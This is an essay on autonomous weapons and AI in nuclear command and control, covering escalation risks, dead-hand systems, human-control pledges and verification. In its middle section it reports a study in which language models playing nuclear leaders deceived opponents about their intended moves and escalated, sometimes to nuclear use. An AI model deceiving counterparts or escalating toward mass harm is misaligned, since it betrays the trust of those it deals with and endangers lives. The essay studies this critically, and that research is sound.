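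A 30-year timeline is less obviously wrong for physical combat, because better software doesn't shorten a missile's flight or build thousands of drones. But Scharre admitted that things he would once have expected by 2040 were already happening.

### Circuit breakers for weapons

American regulators introduced circuit breakers after the 1987 crash and added to them after the 2010 crash. If a share's price stays outside a set band for more than 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Such breakers tripped more than 1,200 times on one day in August 2015. They limit the damage from an error but don't prevent it.

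Scharre wants "human circuit breakers" in autonomous weapons, so that after a certain point a person has to act before the machine can continue. A patrol boat might be allowed to fire once in self-defence and then have to wait for an officer. Because no outside body can halt a battle, each military would have to build the limits into its own weapons.

Work's question also applies here, because a navy whose weapons pause during a missile attack may lose to one whose weapons don't. An enemy who learned the threshold could also trigger a pause on purpose. One London trader later admitted to manipulating the market with fake orders on the day of the crash. These are good reasons not to rely on such limits in an all-out war, but they hardly apply to peacetime patrols, where a pause does little harm and a second shot might do a great deal.

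Scharre also proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Cold War deal that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. He intends it for disputes short of war and doesn't expect countries to keep following the rules once fighting starts.

### From a drone incident to a nuclear threat

The 2019 paper by Horowitz and colleagues distinguishes two ways in which a state can escalate without meaning to. In accidental escalation, the state does something it never intended because of a malfunction, a human error or poor control of its forces. For example, a drone might sink a fishing boat by mistake. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts deliberately but doesn't know that it is crossing an adversary's red line. This could happen if a drone shot down an intruder as ordered and the rival government regarded this as an act of war.

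The two kinds of escalation need different remedies. A circuit breaker can limit a malfunction, but it may never trip if the weapon is working as ordered. Governments can reduce inadvertent escalation by telling each other where their red lines are. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both it and Japan claim. Japan then announced that it would shoot down drones entering its territory, and China replied that it would treat an attack on its drones as an act of war. The exchange was hostile, but afterwards each side knew more about what the other would do.

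Either kind of escalation could lead to nuclear use if one side began losing quickly. Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author in 2019, explains the reasoning in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He suggests that leaders may fear losing a fast conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons (pre-delegation). Leaders could do this merely because they expected a flash war, even if none came.

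Horowitz also gives the case against. States already plan for conventional defeat, and leaders generally dislike limiting their own options. He finds no evidence yet that could settle the matter. But he concedes that some states run conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems. This may be the most plausible route, because an automated strike on what looks like an ordinary communications site could make a government think someone was trying to disable its nuclear forces.

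In a fictional history, three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), described a flash war between the United States and China. Leaders on both sides authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the Pacific, and afterwards nobody fully understands why. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story matches Scharre's concern that people can give the order and still not be in control.

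### Orders that people can bend

Scharre doubts that autonomous weapons would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis safer. A government can tell its forces, "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war," and people will work out roughly what it means. He isn't sure that AI systems would understand the consequences the same way.

Chapter 18 of *Army of None* has a better example. Before sending a U-2 spy plane over Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers agreed that they would attack if it was shot down. When it was, they changed their minds because, as Defence Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled, it might have been an accident. A machine programmed with the original decision would have attacked. Better programming can't fix this problem, because the advisers themselves had been wrong about what they would want.

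The same shootdown also shows people failing to follow orders, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told his side not to fire on American surveillance aircraft. Scharre blames Cuban forces, while CNAS correctly names Soviet troops. On the same day, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 reportedly ordered a nuclear torpedo prepared for launch, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent. Human discretion helped to end the crisis, but it also caused some of the worst moments.

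### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Scharre's claim in chapter 18 that AI was unable to imagine another person's intentions is no longer true. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

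On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Occasionally the software replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move was told it was an accident. This fits the 2019 paper's definition of accidental escalation.

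The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and used this reasoning to deceive them. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and six of eight with one. These figures cover very few games and leave out matches between copies of the same model. The deadlines also came with particular crisis scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference.

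These results bear more on machine judgement than on speed. Deadlines in the game were set by the scenario, and the models had time to write some 780,000 words, about 2,400 a turn. Newer models may behave differently, and a contest that always ends with a winner may discourage backing down. Payne cautions that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason. Still, the models escalated without the time pressure that Scharre fears, so slowing a machine down would not be enough to make it cautious.

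## How much automation nuclear forces should have, and what human control should require

Scharre accepts some uses of AI in nuclear forces and rejects others. He and Depp think AI could make war less likely if it helps militaries detect attacks and keep their ability to retaliate.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre was enthusiastic about using image-recognition software to track mobile missile launchers. He would also like automation to process warnings faster and more reliably, so that leaders could spend more of their few minutes thinking. He also suggests training an AI to argue that an alarm is false. Officers facing a warning would ask it for innocent explanations to check, such as a training tape in the computer, a scientific rocket or a satellite fault.

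Scharre opposes an AI that estimates how likely an attack is, because nobody could test its estimates. A program that offers only innocent explanations for a warning could have a similar effect, since an officer who finds none of them convincing may conclude that the attack is real. It will also produce such explanations during a real attack, so it would be useful mainly for suggesting things that people can check within a minute or two. Developers could at least test it on decades of recorded false alarms.

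Tracking launchers is one of the easiest uses of automation to test, but it may also be one of the more destabilising. Scharre thinks a disarming strike is extremely unlikely to work, because the attacker would have to locate almost every missile in real time and shoot down the rest. But he acknowledges that a government might fear one anyway, and he suspects this is partly why China is building more nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is more worried. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he warns that reliable tracking of launchers and submarines could give states a reason to strike first.

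### The case for automated retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). A dead hand system is meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts them off. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise the argument in *Out of the Loop*, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave so little warning that a first strike could cripple the American command system before anyone ordered a response. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike first. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

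Depp and Scharre reply that the United States should strengthen its second-strike forces instead. More submarines would not be enough, because a crew that survives an attack still needs an order. But submarines at sea can wait for a surviving leader to decide, as long as the order can reach them.

Automation could help orders reach nuclear forces when communications are damaged. Horowitz and colleagues suggest drones that relay signals when satellites fail, and networks that repair themselves. They also describe an American system from 1968 that a person had to start, but that could then keep transmitting orders even if the enemy destroyed the command centres. These systems transmit a decision that a person has made, unlike a fully automated dead hand, which would launch without one.

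### Perimeter

The best-known dead hand is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union reportedly created in the 1980s. Commanders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check for communications from the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set period of about 15 minutes to an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

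According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to reassure their own leaders. That would explain why the Soviet Union did not tell the Americans about it, since secrecy makes little sense if the aim was to deter them. With Perimeter switched on, a leader who saw a missile warning could wait instead of launching at once, because the duty officers could still retaliate if the attack was real and killed him. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and no retaliation would follow.

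The 1983 alarm could not have triggered Perimeter by itself, because the system needed an actual explosion. Perimeter might well be safer for a state that would otherwise launch on warning. But that depends on leaders trusting it enough to wait, and none of these accounts describes a leader who did.

Perimeter also depended on two signals, an explosion and lost contact with headquarters, that a single event could have produced. An accident with a Soviet warhead near Moscow might have set off the sensors and cut the communications. In a conventional war the lines might already have been down, so one explosion would have been enough to complete the pair. The officer in the bunker would then have had less information than Petrov did. He could not have telephoned his superiors, and receiving launch authority would itself have suggested that they were dead.

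Accounts of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system differ. Some former Soviet officials told interviewers that the military investigated and possibly developed a dead hand but never deployed it, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but were unclear about how much of it was automatic. Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it.

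The accounts also differ on what counted as silence from the leadership. Horowitz and colleagues describe a system that waited for an order to halt, while Schwartz and Horowitz describe one that checked whether the link to the leadership was working. The first design could bypass leaders who were alive but slow to respond.

Depp and Scharre want the United States to promise explicitly never to build a dead hand, or any system with a standing order to launch that includes an algorithm. They think current policy already rules out a dead hand.

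### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz start from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one can win by visibly throwing out his steering wheel. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal, but a computer programmed to fire would do so anyway.

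They tested this in three British surveys, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Each member of the public read one version, and the MPs read both.

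In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share of respondents who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line from 10.9 to 20 per cent. The second survey left out the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it had no statistically significant effect on people's willingness to defy the threat.

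The MPs showed the opposite pattern. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. The difference was only 0.18 on the seven-point scale. The public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the MPs saw no significant difference.

There is probably some effect, but it is inconsistent, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any state try to exploit it. Survey respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on, because the automation is in its software. Horowitz and colleagues compare such a government to a driver who tears out his steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know he has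 lost control of the car. The scenario also involved protecting a conquest, so the results don't show whether Lowther and McGiffin's system would deter a first strike.

### Nuclear weapons on drones

Depp and Scharre also want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on recoverable drones, meaning uncrewed aircraft or submarines that can return to base. Missiles have no crew either, but anyone who launches a nuclear missile has decided to carry out a nuclear strike. Someone may send out a drone only as a signal or to have a weapon nearby, so the drone would carry a nuclear weapon outside anyone's physical control before anyone had decided to use it.

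The American military has lost drones before. In 2011 operators lost contact with an RQ-170 stealth drone over Afghanistan, and it ended up in Iran's possession. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact with it.

America's new B-21 bomber will be able to fly some missions without a crew. The general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said in 2016 that it would always have a crew when carrying nuclear weapons, but Depp and Scharre point out that this was not official policy. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in principle go on patrol. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that other states might want such weapons because they could make a second strike more secure and let a ruler who feared a coup leave control to a few trusted people.

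### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their second-strike capability to accept riskier automation. Writing alone in 2026, Horowitz expects states confident in theirs to avoid the riskiest uses. If this is right, the United States would give up little by promising not to build a dead hand. States that doubt their second-strike capability would have the most reason to refuse a similar promise, even though they most need restraining.

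China may be hard to persuade to limit nuclear automation. According to the 2019 paper, American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, and China was investing in AI partly to detect one sooner. Better American tracking of Chinese launchers would presumably add to that fear. Limiting such threats to China's forces could discourage risky automation as much as asking Beijing for a pledge.

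Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggests judging AI by its risks within a country's wider nuclear posture. On this approach, the same faulty warning filter would be much more dangerous in a country that launches on warning than in one that waits for explosions. Lin also suggests keeping meaningful human control over nuclear decisions, and he sees benefits in using AI for predictive maintenance and operational planning.

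Lin's approach is sensible for most uses, and Scharre's list largely follows it. But it requires estimating the risk, and nobody can do that with much confidence for a dead hand. This is a good reason to prefer Scharre's outright rejection of such a system.

### What governments have promised

The broadest American commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. It promised to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the ..." about starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some warning and intelligence work.

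The other commitments are narrower. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover the information behind that decision. Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Its wording on the human role covers carrying out an order but not the advice that led to it.

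Depp and Scharre had pointed to a stronger model, a 2023 bill that would have denied funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". They favor a law because a later administration could not drop it without Congress.

The Trump administration kept the American policy it inherited and restated it in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The new text still covers both "informing and executing" the president's decisions but omits the phrase "all actions critical to".

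Britain, France and Russia have also made commitments, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he would most like a joint statement from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Russia now declares that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but it opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

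The American and Chinese accounts of Donald Trump's November 2026 meeting with Xi differ. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control at all times (Xinhua, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

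Bessent's version covers more kinds of weapon than the 2024 statement, but it is less precise about nuclear use. Two months earlier, the countries had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The dialogue and the reporting channel may be more useful in a crisis than either statement.

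Perimeter shows why the wording matters. By most accounts it left the launch to an officer in a bunker, so neither a promise to keep a human in the loop nor the 2024 statement would necessarily forbid it. The American policy probably would, because it refers to decisions by the president.

### When a person only passes on advice

Depp and Scharre ask whether a person could simply hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to launch a nuclear attack. The 2024 statement would allow this, since the president still decides, and so would the human-action clause in section 1638. Under the 2022 policy, the answer depends on whether handing over the recommendation counts as being "in the loop".

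They also ask which actions are "critical", and whether these include work further down the chain of command. They want the Pentagon to decide whether the person is there only in case the AI fails, or has to analyse the information and develop the options. Someone who only passes on the AI's output adds almost nothing to the president's judgement. The rule will affect the advice the president receives only if someone else understands the evidence and is free to disagree with the machine.

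Depp and Scharre raise the idea of using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data as a technical safeguard. This would extend the American practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor. The benefit depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose, as an invented example, that each wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in a million cases. If a tenth of each system's errors have a shared cause, such as misleading data from the same satellite, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 cases. Requiring the systems to agree would also make missing a real attack more likely.

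In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan borrow from the regulation of civil nuclear power. They would judge the whole command system by its risk of causing an accidental launch, whatever technology it uses. The advantage is that a state could not satisfy this rule merely by adding a person. But regulators can estimate a power station's risk from component failures and test results, while any estimate for a nuclear command system would depend heavily on assumptions.

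Shanahan is more concerned about AI outside the nuclear command system. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many ordinary intelligence and communications networks feed or could feed into them. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he wants continuing studies of how errors could spread between systems.

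Disclosing AI use might help people catch false reports like the one about a Chinese ship's cargo, which AI had made look like ordinary intelligence. Simply labeling a report as AI-assisted will be less useful once analysts use AI for nearly everything. Labels would then need to include what the AI did and who checked it.

A country could adopt most of these measures by itself. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues instead that countries need cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

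In June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as cybersecurity for nuclear command. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. These priorities are reassuring about automated launch, but they don't resolve Shanahan's concern, because intelligence analysis is one of the main ways AI could influence a nuclear decision without anyone having approved it for nuclear use.

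### Promises about software

Scharre admits he doesn't know how countries could verify a pledge of human control. Inspectors can count missile silos, and they can count submarines in port, but a person's role in a launch decision depends on software and procedures. No nuclear power will let a rival examine these, because the rival might find a way to disable them. Even a successful inspection would show only how the system worked that day. Some forty years after Perimeter was created, outsiders still disagree about how automatic it was.

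He thinks pledges are worthwhile anyway. If the United States considers automated launch unwise, it will avoid it whatever other countries do, so it loses nothing by encouraging them to do the same. He compares this to biological weapons, which the United States has renounced. He thinks it would not want them even if other countries had secret programmes, because the weapons could harm their user.

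The comparison works well for a country with secure forces, but less well for one that fears a disarming strike and regards a dead hand as protection. Such a government could sign the pledge and automate in secret. But its rivals would be no worse off for keeping people in charge, as long as their own forces could survive an attack. The pledge could also do some good inside a government that means to keep it, if officials turn it into instructions for the engineers who design the systems and the officers who use them.
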